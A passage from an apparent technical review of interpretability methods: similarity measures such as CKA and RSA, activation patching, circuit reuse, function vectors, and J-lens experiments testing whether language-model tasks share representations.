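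Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can run on another network's activations. The researcher connects the early layers of network 1 to the late layers of network 2 with a small linear layer, and trains only that layer on network 2's task. If the combined network performs about as well as network 2, then network 1's activations contain the information the late layers use, in a form that one linear step can translate. Unlike the other measures, stitching therefore tests whether a representation is usable. The results can differ between the two directions, since one network's activations may contain everything the other uses but not the reverse. The inserted layer, like a probe, may also learn part of the task. Stitching onto an untrained network gives a baseline for this effect.

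### A worked example

Four items are enough to show how a similarity score can differ from a probe's result. Let *p* be an item's position and let *z* be some second property that has nothing to do with position:

| Item | *p* | *z* | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, −10) |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | (−1, 10) |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, −10) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 10) |

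Representation A consists of *p* alone, and representation B is the pair (*p*, 10*z*). A probe that reads only the first number recovers *p* perfectly from both.

For linear CKA, *X*′*X* is 4, and *Y*′*X* has the entries 4 and 0 because *p* and *z* are uncorrelated. The table *Y*′*Y* has 4 and 400 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is just over 400. The squared norm of *Y*′*X* is 16, so the score is 16 / (4 × 400), or about 0.01.

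RSA gives an equally poor result. In A, items 1 and 2 are in the same place, as are items 3 and 4, and every other pair is 2 apart. In B, items 1 and 2 are 20 apart, as are items 3 and 4. The closest pairs, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, are 2 apart, and the remaining two pairs are about 20.1 apart. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances is about −0.5.

For comparison, a two-dimensional copy of A, (3*p*, 4*p*), is A turned onto a slanted line and enlarged five times. No entry of the copy equals the corresponding entry of A, but the arrangement of the items is the same.

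| Measure | A and its copy | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distance tables (RSA) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.01 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is identical, 2 the maximum) | 0 | 1.80 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |

Only CCA gives A and B a high score, because it is unaffected by the stretching of *z* and finds *p* in both. The other measures, unlike a probe for a single variable, give the most weight to whatever varies most. Their low scores correctly reflect that nearly all the variation in B comes from *z*, which A does not contain. CKA would be 0.71 if *z* had the same scale as *p*, and 0.97 if it had half that scale, though the information about *p* would be the same in each case.

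The example also shows that stitching depends on direction. A linear layer can turn B into A by dropping *z*, so later layers built for A would run on B without loss. But later layers built for B would run on A only if they never use *z*.

### Evidence that the scores can mislead

The example is artificial, but its main effect also appears in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses this work, reports that the easy feature accounted for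 over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one for only around 5%.

The hard feature mattered to the network despite its small share. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann moved the activations along the direction for the hard feature, the network's answers about that feature flipped while those about the easy one stayed the same. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one. But when they kept only the two largest principal components of the activations, accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect and accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

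This imbalance distorts RSA. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features scored as less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features. In the 2025 discussion, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task closely resembled networks trained only on the easy task and looked very different from those trained only on the hard one. Someone using RSA to identify the network's sub-models could easily miss the one for the hard task.

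Networks learn easy features first, which partly explains the gap, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways that produce different geometries, so two networks can do the same task with activations that do not match. The bias does not always favour features that are easy to learn, since some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour although they learned colour faster.

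Irrelevant variation can affect CKA in the same way as a dominant feature. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that enough noise in one of two otherwise identical representations makes the CKA between them low.

A few unusual items can also determine the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a set of *n* activations with a copy in which they moved one point. They proved that as the point moves further away, CKA falls towards a limit roughly proportional to 1/*n*, which is close to zero for a large dataset. They also took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and moved its activations for one class away from the others, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped quickly to zero, even though a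 single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both the original and the altered activations.

Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to have whatever CKA scores they wanted between its layers, including patterns that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot when charted, while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look similar, and 85.4% after they made them look dissimilar. Even without this manipulation, the early layers of a normally trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained network and those of one that had memorised random labels, although their filters were drastically different.

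Such deliberate changes may be rare in practice, and Davari and colleagues say they do not want to discredit CKA in general. But dominant items also occur naturally. Large image networks often have a block of later layers with very high CKA with one another, which other researchers traced to a small number of images. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) shows why these images raise the score. When one principal component accounts for almost all the variance in each of two layers, CKA depends almost entirely on how similar those two components are.

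RSA and CKA give similar results on some data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain activity during scene perception, reports a correlation of 0.91 between RSA and CKA scores across brain regions. The two measures could still share an error, because both favour directions with high variance.

### Testing the measures themselves

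Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed judging a similarity measure by whether it responds to changes that affect what a network can do and ignores those that don't. In one test, they deleted principal components, smallest first, from the last-layer representations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a measure as detecting the deletion once the distance between the altered and original representations exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

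CKA detected the damage only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it after about 85% had been deleted, at 70% accuracy, and a weighted form of CCA after about 55%, at 75% accuracy. But the CCA measure was too sensitive to a model's random starting point. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in that starting point as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in the same model.

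Ding and colleagues also ranked pairs of representations by distance and by difference in performance, then correlated the rankings. Across their language tests, the average correlation was 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for weighted CCA. These averages are close, but the correlations varied more from test to test. When components were deleted, for instance, Procrustes reached 0.86 and CKA 0.75. On one set of unusual test sentences, all three measures gave some indication of which models would fail, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.57. On two other sets, which tested antonyms and numbers, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

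In *ReSi*, the largest benchmark so far, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 measures through six tests on networks for language, images and graphs. For some tests, they trained networks in ways that should make them differ. No measure did best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. They recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language models, and neighbour-based measures for images and graphs.

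In one test particularly relevant to shared representations, they added artificial clues to the training data that gave away the right answer to varying degrees, so that some networks came to rely on the clues and others did not. A good measure should rate two networks as more similar if they rely on the same features. For one image network, many measures separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1. For BERT, the best measures scored 0.64 and CKA only 0.38. So even the measure with the best overall record for language can be bad at detecting whether two language models use the same features.

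More recent work has not identified a single best measure. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested new measures on ReSi and another public benchmark, and also describes the performance of similarity measures as very task-dependent. Davari and colleagues suggest using several measures and stating which kind of similarity each one captures.

### Finding the chance level by shuffling

A raw CKA score of 0.5 may not indicate any similarity between two representations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that CKA approaches 1 for unrelated data as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of items. If both sets of activations were independent random numbers, with *n* items and *d* dimensions, the expected score would be roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 items, that is 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 for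 4,000. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower, but it is hard to guess. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this effect.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a correction that works for any measure. The researcher keeps the rows of *X* in order and shuffles the rows of *Y*, so that the activation for Lima in one network is now paired with, say, the activation for Oslo in the other. Each representation keeps its own geometry, and only the link between them is lost. She recomputes the score, repeats this a few hundred times, and finds the threshold *τ* that only 5% of the scores exceed. The corrected score is

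(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*),

where *s* is the score with the true pairing and 1 is the highest possible score. If *s* is below *τ*, the corrected score is zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2. The share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one also gives a *p*-value.

The step matters in the worked example because, with only four items, even a perfect score is no evidence of a relationship. A and its rotated copy have a CKA of 1, but so do a third of all possible shuffles, because many of those shuffles only swap items that have the same position.

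The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap does not depend on the width of the network. With *k* neighbours among *n* items, unrelated representations have an average overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Searching through layers inflates scores further. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of so many scores will be large partly by chance. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score does not solve this problem. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the highest score from each shuffled round, and compare the highest unshuffled score with those. Their correction removed much of the evidence that separately trained networks converge on the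 same overall geometry.

Shuffling has to account for any groups in the data. Two representations of cities, for instance, may agree only on which country each city is in. Testing for finer agreement requires shuffling cities only within their own country.

Even a score well above chance shows only that the two representations are related. They may be similar because both preserve something about the input, such as the spelling of names. One way to correct for this is to make a third table from the inputs alone and use regression to remove its contribution from the other two. Comparison with an untrained network also helps control for this.

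### Comparing two tasks inside one network

All of these measures can also compare representations within one network. Suppose a network like those in Park's study answers questions about both the distance and the compass direction between cities. To find out whether it arranges the cities in the same way for both tasks, a researcher records its activation at the city's identifier token, in the same layer, for each kind of question. The other city in the question also affects the activation, so she averages over many partners for each city. This gives one table per task, with the same city in each row of both tables, such as Lima in row 1 and Lagos in row 2. She centres each table separately to remove any constant shift caused by the task's wording.

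The rows have to match, because every score depends on which item in one table is paired with which item in the other. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) used CKA to compare one network's activations on two different video datasets, and warned that the mismatch between the videos might obscure the differences being measured. Domains with no items in common, such as chess positions and cities, have no natural pairing, so the scores are undefined until the researcher supplies one. She might pair the numbers 1 to 12 with the months of the year, but a low score could then mean only that the pairing was wrong.

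The stability of a similarity score also depends on the number of items compared. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), about 10,000 images were enough for most versions of CKA to give stable scores for image networks. A version that focused on close neighbours needed more images, and its scores varied more with the images sampled.

Using the same items in both tasks can make the two tables similar even if the network computes distances and directions from separate maps. Lima's identifier is the same in both kinds of question, and the residual stream can carry information about it through many layers. The shuffled baseline does not rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between identifiers. The researcher should therefore check whether the score rises above its value at the input layer, before the network has processed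 the question. She should also split each task's questions in half and compare the halves, which gives a rough upper limit for the score between tasks.

If she cares about one variable, such as position, she can avoid the problem in the worked example by first using probes to find the directions that encode position in each task. She then compares the geometry along those directions only. With *z* removed, A and B would match perfectly. The result then depends on the probes, but strong variation in another variable can no longer hide a common map.

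High similarity between representations in two tasks does not establish a common code, in which the same direction represents longitude in both tasks. A network could hold two copies of the same map in different directions, and RSA, CKA and the Procrustes distance would not distinguish them. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which used CKA to measure how instructions placed before a prompt change a language model's activations, notes that equal scores do not imply equal activations.

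Within one layer of one network, however, the axes are the same for both tasks, so the researcher can measure the distance between the two tables without rotating either. If that distance is large but the Procrustes distance is close to zero, the network arranges the cities in the same way for both tasks but encodes them along different directions. A probe trained on distance questions would decode the cities incorrectly in direction questions, even though CKA is close to 1.

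## How can an intervention show that two tasks use the same representation?

Probes and similarity scores describe activations that a network has already produced. To learn whether two tasks use the same representation, a researcher has to change it during a run and see which answers change. The edits to Othello-GPT's board did this for a single task. A more general method is activation patching, which copies part of one run into another:

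1. Run the network on a source input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a base input that should give a different answer.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activation at one chosen place, such as one token position in one layer, with the saved one. Let the later layers compute from it.
4. Check whether the answer has moved towards the source's answer.

Copying a whole layer at every position always produces the source's answer, because the later layers receive no other information. An informative patch copies something smaller, such as one position, one attention head or one direction. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, counts a part of a network as aligned with a grammatical feature if copying that part makes the model behave as though it had read the source sentence.

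An interchange intervention adds a prediction about what the copied part contains. Suppose a network adds three numbers, the base input is 1 + 2 + 4 and the source input is 3 + 5 + 1. If the copied activation holds the sum of the first two numbers, the patched run should add the source's 8 to the base's 4 and answer 12. Neither input gives 12 on its own, so the patch cannot have produced it merely by copying the source's output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the prediction is correct. An early study, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), tested 14 variables at each of 11 layers of BERT. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reported an average accuracy of 90.3% for 31 types of intervention on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and language.

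The formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers variables that are spread over many entries of an activation. If *b* and *s* are the base and source activations and *d* is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

*b* + (*d* · (*s* − *b*)) *d*.

The patched activation has the source's value along *d* and the base's values in every perpendicular direction. Researchers often find *d* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which keeps the network fixed and adjusts *d* until the patched answers match the predictions.

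### One edit, two predicted answers

An edit shows that several tasks use one representation only if it is found on one task and changes the answers to all of them in the way each question requires. Take the earlier example of a network that answers both distance and bearing questions. Suppose for simplicity that the map is flat and that a city lies 1,200 km north and 500 km east of Lagos. Using only distance questions, a researcher finds a direction in the network's activations that seems to encode the eastward coordinate, and works out the edit that raises this coordinate from 500 km to 900 km. She then applies the same edit while the network answers a bearing question.

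| | Distance | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1,300 km | 23° |
| Both tasks use the edited coordinate | 1,500 km | 37° |
| Only the distance task uses it | 1,500 km | 23° |
| The edit merely damages the network | wrong for both positions | wrong for both positions |

The bearing of 37° is persuasive because the researcher never used bearings to find the edit, and because an edit that only made the answer "1,500 km" more likely could not produce that bearing. Moving the city from 500 km east to 500 km west would also test the hypothesis, since it should leave the distance at 1,300 km but change the bearing to 337°.

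An intervention is weaker evidence of a shared representation when the tasks have the same answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that a set of attention heads chosen on a symbolic task also affected a version in ordinary language. Both versions had yes-or-no answers, so the paper notes that they might share only the processing of the answer.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tried a cross-task patch on a language model. For example, the base task might ask for the opposite of "small" in Spanish (*grande*), and the source task for the opposite of "hot" in German (*kalt*). If both tasks first find the English opposite and then translate it, copying that intermediate result from the German run into the Spanish run should change the Spanish answer to *frío*. For pairs of tasks like these, the score of the original answer fell by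 0.95 on average, while the score of the predicted answer rose by only 0.20. The score of the answer in the source's language (here *kalt*) rose by 0.24. So the patch carried over some of the new meaning, but it also carried over the source task's language and mostly disrupted the original answer.

Tests on computer code have been more successful. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, asked whether models represent what a program computes separately from the programming language. They recorded activations at a fixed piece of text that followed every instruction, then blocked the model from attending to the instruction. For example, to change a Java request from summing digits to multiplying them, they calculated the average difference in activations between the two requests in other languages and added it to the activations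 in the Java run. They counted the edit as successful only if the resulting program passed six unit tests for the new function.

In three recent language models and one recurrent network, edits estimated from other programming languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits estimated in the same language. When a prompt specified neither a function nor a language, adding a separate edit for each often produced the right program in the right language. The same edits failed in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code. The tests covered only four functions per model, and the instructions had the same wording in every language, which probably helped. The separation was also incomplete, since an edit for programming style that came from Haskell made a model write Java that resembled Haskell.

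Christensen and colleagues also trained two small transformers on artificial data in which the same "functions" recurred in eight "languages". The two models predicted the data almost equally well. Combined edits worked 99% of the time in the model that could attend only to the last eight tokens, but 9% of the time in the one that could attend to everything. The second model kept little information where the researchers made their edits, so the low success rate does not show that it lacked a shared representation.

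### Ways an edit can mislead

Patching can create an activation that the network would never produce normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.4 from the centre. They found that three common methods, including DAS, push the activations of real networks outside their normal distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that normal inputs don't use. The edit may then produce the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism, or change behaviour that nobody is testing. Adding a penalty for abnormal activations to the training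 of DAS reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the interventions less accurate. In a test of sharing, the same edit may keep activations within the normal range for distance questions but not for bearing questions, so it could fail on bearing questions even if both tasks use the same representation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network with three hidden neurons in which patching can produce exactly the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive. The first neuron copies the input, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The third copies the input and normally determines the output. Let the output be twice the second neuron plus the third. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first,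 along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, adds 2 to each of them. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied the third neuron from the second run.

To detect this, the paper suggests removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output, then patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. A researcher can also check whether the remaining part varies much across ordinary inputs.

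In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole activation alongside the effect of any learned part. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS had learned from film reviews moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer back, and the larger effect does not mean that the part isolates the variable more cleanly. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding it for ever larger effects. In tests of sharing, it is also safer to learn the direction on one task only, because training it on both could combine two separate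 codes, as a probe trained on several domains can.

Ablation, which removes a component or sets its output to zero, can make the component seem less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after removing single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete, but it varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original effect. If a component serves two tasks but has a backup for only one, removing it will damage only the other, and the tasks will appear to have separate mechanisms.

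Finally, a large enough change in any direction may affect the answer. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) copied parts of activations from a model that had undergone reinforcement learning into the original model. Copying along eight directions linked to the model's reasoning closed 50% of the accuracy gap between the two models. Copying along eight random directions closed 10%, and copying along the eight directions with the most variation in activations closed 25%. Without these two controls, the effect would look more specific to the reasoning directions than it is. To show that tasks share a variable, researchers should run the controls on every task and also test an edit that sets the variable to a wrong value. For instance, moving the city to 700 km east instead of 900 km should not give a bearing of 37°.

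### Do tasks reuse the same components?

Before testing for shared variables, researchers asked whether tasks depend on the same parts of a network. They call the parts that matter for a task its circuit. These are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons that follow attention).

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and should continue with "Matthew". In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. The researchers used path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another by holding other routes between them fixed. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads (78%). Both circuits detect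 a repeated word and use it to choose what to copy. In the name task, "inhibition heads" steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, these heads were active but sent no useful signal, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads, and one other head from the name circuit, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy on the colour task rose to 93.7%. The later heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap, because knowledge of one task correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in the other.

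Overlap is common even between unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. They repeated this with individual neurons, and estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

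| | Heads and MLP blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | Single neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, circuits were consistent within a task but barely specific to it. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and mix of components, so the selected components mattered, but they mattered about as much for other tasks. Addition was an exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

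The choice of method also affected the overlap. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of components they shared divided by the number of distinct components across both. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. One of these heads directed most of its attention to the start of the text, which suggests a general role.

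A shared component is weaker evidence than a shared variable. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block for unrelated calculations in different directions. Both tasks may also need the block for something general, such as recalling what words mean. In either case, removing it damages both tasks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that patching one attention head in Gemma 4 31B reduced accuracy on a recall task from 94% to 56%, so the task depended on that head. But the patched model gave the source's answer only 52% of the time, about chance, so the head alone did not carry the remembered content.

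Two tasks can also share a variable without using the same neurons, since different neurons can write the same direction into the residual stream. In the city example, removing a component could show that distances and bearings both depend on it, but only editing the represented position could make both answers correct for a new place.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Patching can also test whether a model represents the task itself in a shared way. Given the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", a language model infers that it should give opposites. Researchers have extracted that instruction as a vector in two ways. In the first, they take the residual stream activation at the last token before the answer, called a task vector, and paste it over the activation at the same point in a prompt without examples. In the second, they build a function vector from the outputs of attention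 heads. They patch heads one at a time into prompts with scrambled examples and keep the few that best restore the right answer. They then average each of these heads' outputs over many normal prompts, add up the averages, and add the sum to the residual stream of a new prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that function vectors, which represent the task a model should do, made models perform that task in prompts without examples and in ordinary text. Sums of these vectors also made models perform combined tasks, to some extent. Later work summarised by Christensen and colleagues found that some task representations transfer between text and images, but that written instructions and worked examples rely on largely different function-vector mechanisms. Successful transfer shows that different prompts evoke a usable representation of the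 same task, but it doesn't show that two tasks use the same facts.

Transfer between formats is also uneven. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) patched activations between differently worded templates for the same task. Average recovery was low, between 0.10 and 0.30 depending on the model, and most of it came from easy tasks.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that two function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. They then used representational similarity analysis to find attention heads whose outputs grouped prompts by concept regardless of format, and summed these outputs into "concept vectors". In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads for concept vectors did not overlap with the top 20 for function vectors.

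Opiełka and colleagues gave this model a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". A function vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from French examples promoted French words instead, and one from multiple-choice prompts mainly promoted an opening bracket. Concept vectors from the same three sources raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively. But they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that is already present but not to start one. The model therefore has a common code for the concept, but mostly uses a different set of heads to perform the task.

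Even within one prompt, representations that can transfer the task to another prompt appear only at certain tokens. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from Google's Gemma 3 models at each formatting token in a series of questions and answers. Inserting the vector from the colon just before an answer into a prompt without examples usually enabled the model to perform the task. For most tasks, vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect, although a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens.

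The vectors worked better when the prompt contained more examples, but not for every task. In two of 14 simple tasks, counting colours and counting fruits in short lists, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with the examples in its prompt. When an answer had several parts, each requiring a different task, the vector from the colon supported only the first part. Representations for the later parts formed at the commas before them, though patching the commas alone did not fully restore those tasks. The vector for giving opposites also differed when that was the first of several tasks rather than the only one. Li and colleagues patched one token at one layer at a time, so their method could miss a more stable representation of the task spread over several tokens or layers.

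## Is there a common format that many operations in a language model read?

Most of the tests described so far were for representations shared between two tasks or two versions of one task. A network could also write many kinds of intermediate result in a single format that any later operation can use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain has specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and a small shared workspace holds a few items at a time and makes them available to all the processors.

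Transformers aren't designed with a workspace, so the researchers had to look for one in the activations. They started from one assumption, that the model should be able to put the workspace's contents into words. In each layer, they searched for directions that make particular words more likely later in the text, then tested whether other operations use the same directions.

### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word

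Let *h* be the residual stream at one token in a middle layer, and let *z* be the residual stream in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. Adding a small vector *δ* to *h* changes *z* by approximately *Jδ*, because the later layers carry the change forward. Here *J* is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one entry of *z* changes as one entry of *h* changes.

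*J* depends on the text, because the later layers can use the same activation differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 samples of text and over the token positions within each sample. The average, *A*, keeps the effects that a change tends to have across many contexts. The model turns *z* into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying it by an output matrix *W*. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the average effect of *δ* on the scores is therefore

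*WAδ*.

The table *WA* has one row per token. If the row for "France" is the vector *v*, the score for "France" changes by the dot product *v* · *δ*. For a given size of *δ*, this score rises the most when *δ* points along *v*. The method, which the paper calls the Jacobian lens or J-lens, therefore gives one direction per token in every layer. An activation that points strongly along the "France" direction tends to make the model output "France" at some point, though not necessarily as the next token.

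An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the middle-layer activation by *W* directly, as if the later layers changed nothing. It agrees with the J-lens in the last few layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. On questions with a hidden intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted weighted sums of J-lens vectors can produce practically any activation. The J-space contains only sums of a few J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) with nonnegative weights. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

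### One edit, several questions

In the experiment most relevant to shared representations, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts that mentioned France and asked for its capital, language or continent. At every token, through a band of middle layers, they swapped the activation's coordinates along the "France" and "China" vectors and left everything else unchanged. With this same edit, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency changed to the yuan. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

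The design avoids two of the problems with interventions described earlier, because the researchers didn't fit the direction to any of these questions and each question required a different new answer.

The result was less uniform across other subjects. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per function. The edit put the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 cases (40%). It succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Months did better than animals. In most failures, the model still gave the answer for the original word, often with the new answer ranked lower.

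Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total to 101 of 192. This figure is harder to interpret because the doubled edit does more than replace one country with another. In the example above, it would change the coordinates to −5 and 10, which could push the activation outside its normal range.

Swaps worked best when the activation already pointed strongly along the original word's vector, as it did for countries. This alignment was weak for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a shared way that the vectors for number tokens do not match. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so it supports a common code for countries much better than one for everything.

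Even for countries, the operations may share less than the result suggests. The prompt contains the word "France", and the model has to identify the country to answer any of the questions. The edit changes which country it identifies. The model could then look up the capital, the language and the continent in three unconnected stores, and the answers would still change together. So the experiment shows that the operations read a common code for *which* country is in question, but not that the model's knowledge about China forms one structure.

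### Steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer

Other experiments edited concepts that the model had to infer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" ranked high in the J-lens in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the inferred concept for a random one from the same category made the matching answer rank first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

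Swapping the vector for an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the vector for the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" swap changed the answer only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector, both swaps should work at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They built a probe direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different things about it. They then split this direction into a J-space part, which accounted for about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as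 predicted 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to pass through the J-space. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so some influence is expected. But this does not explain why a swap should produce "6", since the lens selected the "ant" vector for its effect on the word "ant".

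Arithmetic gives a clear example of several operations reading one format. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. When the researchers edited Sonnet 4.5 on the same problem, replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 favoured 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same number led to different answers because a different operation used it in each case. Some numbers evidently do enter the J-space, even though the number-word swaps failed. But swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model appears to do the first addition elsewhere and write only its result in the common format.

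### What the model does without the common format

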